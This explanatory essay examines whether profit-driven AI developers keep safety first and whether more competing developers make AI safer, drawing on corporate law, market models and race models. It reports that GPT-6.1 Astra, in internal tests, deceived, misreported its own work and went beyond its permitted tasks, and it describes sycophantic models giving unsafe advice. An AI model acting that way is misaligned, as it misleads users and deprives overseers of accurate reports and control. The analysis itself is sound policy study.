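# Profit and Safety in AI Development, and Whether More Developers Make AI Safer

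## The two claims and the terms they use

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which is owned by Alphabet. Training costs so much that each depends on investors or a rich parent company. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares their mission statements and finds that all three promise to benefit humanity. People disagree about whether the public can leave safety to companies in this position. They also disagree about whether the world is safer with many such companies, or with companies that differ from one another, than with a few similar ones.

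OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, illustrates the disagreement about profit. Rai (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had been due out in October, but in internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It was also less likely to give up when a task became hard, which was an improvement, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Now suppose that the test results had been doubtful rather than plainly bad, and that a rival was a week away from releasing a comparable model. The company would lose customers by waiting, and nobody could be sure that waiting was necessary. Should it release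 the model, and who should decide?

### What "safety comes first" can mean

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that "safety comes first", but people use the phrase in at least three ways that lead to different decisions.

Putting safety before profit can mean giving it absolute priority, so that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any amount of profit. The operating agreement of the profit-making subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 came close to this. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes its clause that the company's duty to its mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". But that mission included benefits as well as safety: safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) should exist and benefit everyone. A manager could therefore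 cite those benefits as a reason to release a system.

It can also mean a threshold, a fixed level of safety that a product must meet before the company releases it. Above that level, the company may pursue profit as it likes. Safety frameworks, the rules developers publish on which model capabilities require which safeguards, usually take this form. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a threshold when explaining that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. Astra's progress in other areas could not make up for that shortfall.

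It can also mean that safety counts heavily but is weighed against other things. Jain spoke this way too: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The two remarks are compatible if OpenAI weighs safety against other things when it decides where to set the bar, and then doesn't move it. A large part of the dispute is whether a company will leave the bar in place once a great deal of money depends on it.

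In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a company deciding whether to delay a model's release for a couple of months of extra tests. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the tests would lower the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent and the delay would cost $1 billion.

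- Under absolute priority the company waits, and it goes on waiting for as long as more testing lowers the risk at all. Since every model carries some risk, it may never release anything.
- Under a threshold of 3 per cent the company releases today. Under a threshold of 1 per cent it releases neither today nor in two months.
- A company that weighs the two multiplies the half-point fall in risk by the cost it assigns to an accident. If that cost is $100 billion, the tests are worth $0.5 billion and the company releases. If it is $300 billion, they are worth $1.5 billion and the company waits.

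If *r* is risk and *p* is profit, a developer following absolute priority chooses the option with the lowest *r* and uses *p* only to break ties. With a threshold, the developer chooses the option with the highest *p* among those where *r* is no greater than some limit *r\**. With a balance, the developer chooses the option with the highest *p* − *wr*, where *w* is the cost assigned to an accident.

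Bring in the rival, and let the cost of delay rise to $2 billion. Nothing changes under absolute priority or under a threshold that stays put. The company that valued an accident at $300 billion, and was going to wait, now releases. A weight that looks heavy on paper can therefore give way as competition gets tougher, with nobody at the company caring any less about safety than before. (There is a complication: if the rival's model is more dangerous, the company can argue that keeping customers away from it is itself a gain in safety. Then "safety" has come to mean the safety of the world rather than of the company's own model, and even absolute priority could favour release.)

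### Three positions on profit

Some people hold that profit and safety mostly align. They argue that customers don't want a product that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a careful company earns more. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, says this effect holds only to the extent that consumers want safer systems and can tell which ones are safer. The argument doesn't cover accidents that mostly hurt people other than the customer.

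Others think that profit and safety conflict often enough to matter, and that a company should bind itself to put safety first when they do. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic acted on something like this view when they chose unusual legal structures. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, defended this view against OpenAI in 2025, telling Frazier that the company had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit, and that its plan to restructure would end that obligation by default.

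The remaining position accepts that profit and safety conflict but denies that companies should settle the conflict. Lévesque offers one reason, which is that the leading companies eventually resolve it in favour of financial interest, whatever their structures. Frazier wants a federal charter for frontier developers, under which a single authority such as Congress would review and approve their corporate structures. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, divide the role between the state and the company. The law would require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board, and the company's own directors would sit on it.

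Letting outsiders decide doesn't remove the profit motive, because companies lobby. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he believes many people at the big American developers sincerely hold their views on safety. He also points out that cheaper rivals threaten these companies, which gives them a commercial reason to want strict rules.

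The disagreement is partly about facts (how often caution costs money, and whether companies keep their promises when it does) and partly about who has the right to impose a risk on other people. Someone could believe that a company would make excellent decisions about safety and still think it has no right to make them.

### Four things people call decentralisation

The claim that more developers make AI safer has prominent supporters. In a podcast interview covered in Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI could go very wrong if people lose control to systems far more capable than themselves, or if one entity becomes much more powerful than everyone else. Because of the second danger, he prefers a world of competing companies with different approaches. He runs one of those companies, so he gives up little by holding this view.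 The technologist Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, goes further and regards concentration of power as the greatest risk. He says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

As that concession shows, much of the disagreement is about what the main danger is. If it is one organisation having too much power, extra developers seem to offer protection. If it is that any one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, each extra developer seems to add another possible source of catastrophe and another competitor in a race, meaning a contest that rewards arriving before rivals. Forethought's researchers considered both dangers when they asked whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into one project. They thought a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies but also concentrate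 power. Their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good, but they called the question very unclear and warned readers against confidence that a merger would be good.

The word "decentralisation" makes the argument harder to follow, because people use it for at least four things:

- more frontier developers;
- open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it;
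- diversity, or developers that differ in their methods, ownership, aims or country;
- power or oversight spread over many parties.

Any of these can exist without some of the others. Ten companies might train the same kind of model by the same method, on similar data and with money from the same investors. These would be many developers with very little diversity, and a flaw in the shared method could appear in all ten models. A government laboratory and a private company that used quite different methods would be more diverse, though there are only two of them. If a single company releases open weights, thousands of people may run the model on their own machines, but every copy starts with the same flaws.

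Many parties can share oversight of AI even if only one project develops it. For example, many states could jointly oversee the project, each with the right to inspect it and block a release. Forethought's researchers describe a milder arrangement, in which one project trains the models, many companies adapt them and compete to sell access, and formal limits restrict what the project may do. They doubt it would last, because a company in a competitive market has to offer good access to survive, whereas a single project would offer it only by policy, which is easier to reverse.

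Naam separates two of the meanings in his argument. He thinks that several competing companies with closed models carry much less risk than one laboratory, and that open weights add a further benefit. A critic could accept his point about competition but reject the one about open weights.

Which part of the industry someone means also matters. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen that the Decentralization Research Center published in October 2026, draws on thirty-six interviews with people who build or study alternatives to the large companies. It reports working systems everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. Many independent applications may therefore depend on a few models and even fewer chip factories.

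### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

A company's board of directors, or managers who answer to it, make the release decision, so the law on directors' duties is relevant to the dispute about profit. For many American companies, that law comes from Delaware, where they are incorporated. OpenAI is one of them, although its headquarters are in California.

The clearest recent ruling on an ordinary Delaware company is Vice Chancellor Laster's in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most shareholders own shares in many companies and so do well when the whole economy does well, and that Meta's directors therefore owed it to them to avoid harming the economy. He was complaining about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. Laster's example is a factory that picks a cheaper and dirtier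 process, keeps all of the saving and leaves its neighbours with most of the pollution. McRitchie contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board cited as spending on safety with the $44 billion that the company spent on buying back its own shares in 2021.

Laster dismissed the case. Directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, whatever else those shareholders own. Orrick, the law firm which defended Meta's board, sums up the duty as maximising the corporation's long-term value (*Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties*, 2024).

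An ordinary company does not have to release a profitable model if it doubts the model's safety. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. A board may therefore hold a model back because it judges that an accident would ruin the company in the long run. According to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), it may also do so to avoid harming outsiders, provided that shareholders tolerate the decision. Shareholders cannot force a board to take such harm into account, but statutes can, because directors who knowingly break the law for profit breach their duty. For this reason, Laster advised reformers to look beyond state corporate law. Asking it to do more than require companies to obey other laws is, he wrote, "to pick the wrong tool for the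 job".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are PBCs, while Alphabet is an ordinary company whose directors do not have this duty. In a PBC, safety is one consideration among several, and the board decides how much weight to give it. The statute sets no threshold and gives the public benefit no priority, although a company may add stricter terms of its own.

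Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so someone harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue the board for striking the balance badly, though they can still bring other kinds of lawsuit. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares can bring that claim or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, those who own shares worth $2 million, if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing lowers the minimum holding from $20 billion to $2 million. The shareholders must also show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

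A PBC's directors thus have more permission than obligation. Michael Dorff of the UCLA School of Law sees value in that permission, saying in HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that it lets companies with a sincere mission pursue it without fear of being sued. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites other scholars who consider the form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary company's board that wants to be careful.

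The chapter takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who explain how a careful company can stop being careful even if most of its owners would rather it didn't. A bidder offers to buy the company at a good price and run it in a more harmful and more profitable way. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so each accepts the offer. Boards expect this and choose the profitable course themselves to keep bidders away. Founders can block the process by keeping voting control or by entrenching the board. The chapter argues that in AI companies the pressure comes less from ordinary shareholders than from employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits, and that defences against shareholders do not address that pressure.

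### The kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot rerun the AI industry with a different number of developers to see how safety changes. Economic models can show which assumptions make competition dangerous or helpful, but not which assumptions are true of AI. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the number of competitors and observe how people behave, but the stakes are far smaller than those a trillion-dollar company faces. Studies of other industries, such as aviation and medicine, have real stakes and long records, but it is hard to know how closely those industries resemble AI. Measurements of AI models can show whether systems from different developers make the same mistakes, which is much more relevant to diversity than to profit.

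The conduct of developers is the most direct evidence about profit, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results. Outsiders know the results mainly from OpenAI's own description, and they cannot tell what the company would have done if the results had been a little better or a rival a little closer. Comparisons of legal structure, such as Lévesque's, cover three companies that also differ in age, size and line of business, so it is hard to attribute what each company did to its structure alone. Laws and contracts show who has the power to stop a release, but only a case where stopping would be expensive can show whether those people would use it, and there have been few such cases.

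## When a company profits from safety and when it does not

Whether a careful company earns more than a careless one depends a good deal on who gets hurt when a product goes wrong.

### Who bears the harm

If a bank pays for an AI coding assistant that deletes one of its databases, the bank will complain and may switch to a rival, so the developer has a good commercial reason to prevent the next accident. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that this reason weakens when customers cannot find out how likely failures are or how much they would cost. The bank will notice a missing database the same day, but it may not discover subtle security holes in the assistant's code until years later, when it can no longer tell which supplier was to blame.

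Other harms fall on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses AI to make intimate images of another person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, but the customer got what he wanted, so the developer loses money only if a court, a regulator or an angry public makes it pay.

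A large enough catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the developer's own staff, but self-preservation may not make the developer careful enough. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, explains why. A developer whose AI could automate the whole economy stands to gain trillions of dollars, but if that AI wiped out humanity, the developer would never be held liable for anyone else's death. Its managers would weigh the possible gain against the risk to their own lives, but not against the risk to the other eight billion people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should still accept greater risks than would make sense for humanity.

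The same thing happens with disasters that fall short of extinction, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage, preventing the accident is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company's owners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably also feel that they are fighting to survive, despite the high valuations, and that this leads them to take even less care to prevent rare disasters. A company that expects to fail next year without a successful product has little to lose from a risk of ruin the year after.

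### The argument that safety sells

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of the view that safety is profitable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told *Fortune* that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI. Businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and he argued that models also need these qualities for the world to avoid disaster. Anthropic had reportedly begun preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him a reason to want investors to believe this. The more ambitious form of the argument, which supporters often call a "race to the top", holds that if safety wins customers, rivals have to copy the careful company or lose business, and standards rise across the industry without any new law.

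The argument is most persuasive when the same property of a model protects both the customer and everyone else. A business doesn't want an assistant that goes beyond its permitted tasks, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, and nobody else wants a very capable AI that does so either. Business customers can also run trials and negotiate contracts, so they are more likely than most people to notice the fault.

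But a model that the customer can control is safe for other people only if the customer means well. A fraudster also wants a model that follows instructions reliably. A safeguard that makes the model refuse him protects his victims, who are not paying for it. When the safeguard mistakenly blocks a legitimate customer's request, that customer has a small reason to prefer a less careful competitor.

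When a product earns more the longer people use it, profit can conflict even with the interests of the paying customer. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companions, apps that people use for friendship or romance, are gaining users rapidly, while the evidence on their users' mental health is mixed. They also describe sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's stated preferences rather than the facts. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models without this training.

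If people enjoy the warmth and come back for it, a company can earn more from the less reliable model, and a customer who compared published scores would see no difference. The researchers measured errors, not revenue, so the experiment shows that profit and reliability could conflict, but not how often they do. Companies do not always give in to this commercial pressure. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Still, the claim that customers want safety is much more plausible for a bank buying software than for a lonely person choosing a companion.

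### How much safety a market would buy

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much profit-seeking companies would spend on safety if no one forced them to. His example is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, which damages the agency's reputation. A single provider supplies the underlying model to all of them. The companies move in this order:

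1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. The provider bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to give its own version.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

At each step the companies work out what will happen later and choose whatever earns them the most. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

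*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *n* is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*. The rest, *b*/*n*^β, is the cost of the accidents that more training would prevent: *b* measures how expensive they are, and β how quickly they become rarer as the data grows.

With β = 0.5, four times the data halves this accident cost. Suppose *b* is $2. With 100 training examples, accidents cost 20 cents per customer, with 400 they cost 10 cents, and with 1,600 they cost 5 cents. The first halving takes 300 extra examples and saves 10 cents. The next takes 1,200 and saves only 5. At some point another example costs more than it saves, and a profit-seeking agency stops there. In Tsoy's model it stops at

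*n* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of one example and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs. This formula gives a feel for how well penalties work. If a regulator doubled *b* by raising fines, and β were still 0.5, the agency would use 59 per cent more safety data but would have only about 21 per cent fewer preventable accidents.

Tsoy finds that competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole does not, because the customers have only moved from one agency to another. If five agencies offer fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), β is still 0.5 and the provider does little safety training, each agency ends up with 76 per cent more safety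 data than would maximise their joint profit.

Under the same formulas, more competitors do not always bring more safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's safety data by about 22 per cent, because each has a smaller business to protect. The amount that would maximise joint profit falls faster, by about 47 per cent, so the agencies look increasingly generous by comparison. If the number of agencies keeps growing, the total eventually rises again, because the provider's training helps all of them at once and becomes more worthwhile with each new customer. In a large enough market, the agencies may leave safety training entirely to the provider.

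The provider may nevertheless spend too little. It pays the whole cost of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose $1 million of training would save the agencies $1.5 million between them, and the provider can bargain for half of any saving. It would get back $750,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it jointly, but each negotiates separately. Whenever the agencies do some safety training of their own, the provider spends less than would be best for the industry.

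That result is the more relevant one for frontier developers, since they are providers in this sense. Tsoy assumes that providers suffer no direct loss from accidents at the agencies, which may be too pessimistic for a company as prominent as OpenAI. He also sketches a version with several providers. They have to charge less, because an agency can threaten to switch, but they spend the same amount on safety as before, so adding developers makes AI cheaper without changing how safe it is.

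All of this concerns everyday errors, and Tsoy says explicitly that his analysis does not account for catastrophic risks. The formula would be hard to extend to them because it assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as companies collect more data, and that the company responsible bears their cost. A company that has never had a catastrophe has no data from one to learn from, and if it had one, most of the harm would fall on other people.

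### How a weak rule can lower safety

If providers spend too little on safety, a government might set a minimum standard. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a standard can make matters worse if it applies only to the companies that adapt a model. They too assume that a general developer moves first and a specialist then adapts the model for a particular use. They also assume that customers pay more for a safer product, that the two companies share the revenue, and that the cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement.

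In their worked case, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without any rule. If the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it cuts its own contribution to zero. The specialist does all the work, barely breaks even and stops at exactly 0.49. The rule has made the product slightly less safe and shifted nearly all the profit to the developer. The drop in safety is tiny here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies split the revenue, so long as each gets a share.

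They also find that rules on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies can't reach this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise, but a law makes the promise credible. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. Another may be that strict rules hurt their cheaper rivals.

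In Tsoy's model, standards do not backfire. A standard below the current level changes nothing and a higher one raises safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. He argues that Laufer and colleagues get a different result because they use a simpler cost formula and do not directly model competition among the specialists. With so few models to compare, it is hard to say which of the two is closer to the real market. Both results suggest that a standard should cover the developer as well as the companies that use its models.

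### What markets leave out

In both models, companies spend money on safety because accidents or disappointed customers cost them money. Bengio and colleagues are mostly concerned with harms for which this isn't true. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Courts could in principle make developers pay, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because responsibility is divided among those who develop a model, build on it, deploy it and use it.

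Competition can make the problem worse by penalising companies that delay a release. Bengio and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments that see AI as strategically important. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

Much of this is theory. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about underinvestment but acknowledges that empirical evidence is scarce. The argument from externalities is strong because it assumes little more than that people generally take less care to prevent harms that fall on others. But it predicts only that companies will do less about safety than society would want, and they could still do quite a lot.

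### The cost of waiting

Delay can also harm the public. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people die of those diseases while developers run more tests. So even someone who cared nothing for profit might refuse to give safety absolute priority.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case at length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, medicine reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Where *x* is the chance of its going badly, launching now gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

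(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or in other words if *x* is below about 97 per cent. This startling number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom also considers delaying a launch rather than never launching, and asks how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. Suppose, for example, that someone with 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year, and that the risk of a disastrous launch is 20 per cent today but safety research halves it every year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 90 per cent, which is well worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before it happens. A second year raises it to 95 per cent and is also worth waiting for. A third raises it to 97.5 per cent and is only just worth the wait, and after that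 people should stop waiting. In Bostrom's own model, it is best to launch almost at once when the initial risk is low, and otherwise usually to wait less than ten years. The best delay is much longer if the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly.

In the economist Charles Jones's work, as Bostrom summarises it, extra consumption adds less to people's lives as they get richer, while extra years remain as valuable as ever. A rich society may therefore do better to hold back growth and put more effort into safety. In Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. The answer is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So the case for haste is mainly medical, and is much weaker for an AI that would only make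 people richer.

People may also learn what the dangers are by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, is part of a body of work that, according to Tsoy, examines how fast to adopt AI while its risks are not fully known. If a year's delay could reveal that a system is much more dangerous than it looked, the delay is worth more than the safety research done in that year, because people can still change their minds.

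The most important objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it counts only people who are alive today. If future generations matter as well, a few years' delay is worth accepting for even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction. If humanity could last another million years, a ten-year delay would use up only 0.001 per cent of that time. Bostrom accepts the point, and he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left this perspective out to avoid making the paper even longer, and that it matters for an overall judgement.

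Even counting future generations, delaying AI may not be better, because AI might also protect them from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, and to increase it otherwise.

Other critics worry about how people will use the argument. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it a technically correct calculation that assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems", and predicted that people would quote it in favour of going faster anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to the criticism on LessWrong that he doesn't hold the view in question all things considered,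 and that it is useful to study one part of a complicated moral problem at a time.

The comparison with surgery has another weakness when the head of a company makes the decision. A patient accepts a risk to his own life, whereas a developer would be accepting one on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it. One company's delay also harms the public much less than one might infer from Bostrom's figures. If OpenAI holds back a model for two months and a rival releases something similar in the meantime, patients and researchers lose very little, and OpenAI bears most of the loss.

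Even Bostrom's recommendation would be hard for such a company to follow. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, because that is when researchers can do the most useful safety work on the actual system. By then, the company would have spent the money to build its most valuable product ever and earned almost nothing from it.

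## Race models and the effect of each added developer

A company that pauses just before deploying its most valuable product risks losing income, and a rival may finish while it waits. Economists study this problem with race models, in which several developers each choose how fast to go or how much care to take. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In these models, unlike the case of Tsoy's travel agencies, being ahead is valuable in itself and one developer's accident can ruin all of them.

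Race models are a natural tool for studying the effect of one more developer, because the modeller can add a fourth to three and hold other conditions fixed. The answer depends on whether the modeller fixes the industry's total money or the money each developer has, and whether they fix the total danger or the danger from each developer.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model that later papers on AI races cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Only the winner's AI matters, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

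A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled it or anyone else is, and that *n* teams have all settled on the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety slightly makes a disaster more likely if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. In return, each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it. The teams stop cutting when the cost equals the gain:

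1/*n* = *es*/μ, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

(or full safety, if that comes to more than 1). With an extra team, each team loses less by cutting corners, because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it is now less likely to win. The reward for cutting corners does not increase. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. A higher μ means that skill counts for more compared with corner-cutting. With μ = 4 and *e* still at 1, two or three teams run no risk, and five run a risk of 20 per cent.

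Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams with more information. If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1). If everyone's skill is public, only the two most skilled teams affect the outcome. The leader sets its safety at its lead in skill divided by *e*, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

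For two teams with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the average risk is zero when neither team knows either team's skill, 56 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both teams' skills are public. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and under their equations ignorance is always safest. But the example also shows that a team that already knows its own skill may take more care once it can see that its rivals are well behind.

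An extra team can sometimes lower the risk too. Suppose each team knows only its own skill, μ is 1 and enmity (*e*) is very low, at 0.1. Adding a third team then reduces the average risk from 39.4 to 37.5 per cent, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two, and a more skilled team can take more precautions and still win. With these settings, this small reduction disappears once *e* rises above one-seventh. Enmity between companies that compete for the same customers and investors is probably well above that.

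The model makes two important simplifications. Teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. A careless team that comes second also does no damage, however dangerous its unfinished system, so the model leaves out the most obvious reason to worry about extra developers.

### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. To isolate the effect of the number of firms, they hold the industry's total resources fixed, so two equal firms would have half each and four would have a quarter each.

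They find that splitting the pool among more firms moves it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. One explanation is that a firm that speeds up takes its added chance of winning from its rivals. Those rivals hold half the chance of winning when there are two equal firms, and nine-tenths when there are ten. The harm from a disaster, however, falls on every firm, whoever causes it.

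Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

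A firm can rationally join a race that it would prefer nobody ran, as some invented figures show. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to the firm, doom would cost it $200 billion, and the chance of doom is 40 per cent whoever wins. The expected value of building AGI first is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or minus $20 billion, so the firm would rather nobody built it. But if rivals will build it regardless, staying out is worth minus $80 billion. Joining with a one-in-four chance of winning adds $15 billion, so the firm joins because that reduces its expected loss to $65 billion.

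*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, which treats each firm's investment as an option it can exercise now or later. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. Both results show that a company's willingness to race is poor evidence that it expects the race to end well, though neither shows that today's companies are in that position.

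A government might try to slow all developers by restricting computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms with more resources always reach AGI sooner, but whether those resources raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than simply taxing or restricting resources.

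Companies in this position have another reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all companies relieves each one of the pressure to keep pace by giving up safety.

### How much delay a racing developer will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that each developer has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. An added developer brings its own rather than taking a share of everyone else's. Each developer devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

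He measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the period. A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. Going slower lowers cumulative hazard by letting safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but raises it by exposing the world to each level for longer. When the first effect is larger, a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by an amount *V*.

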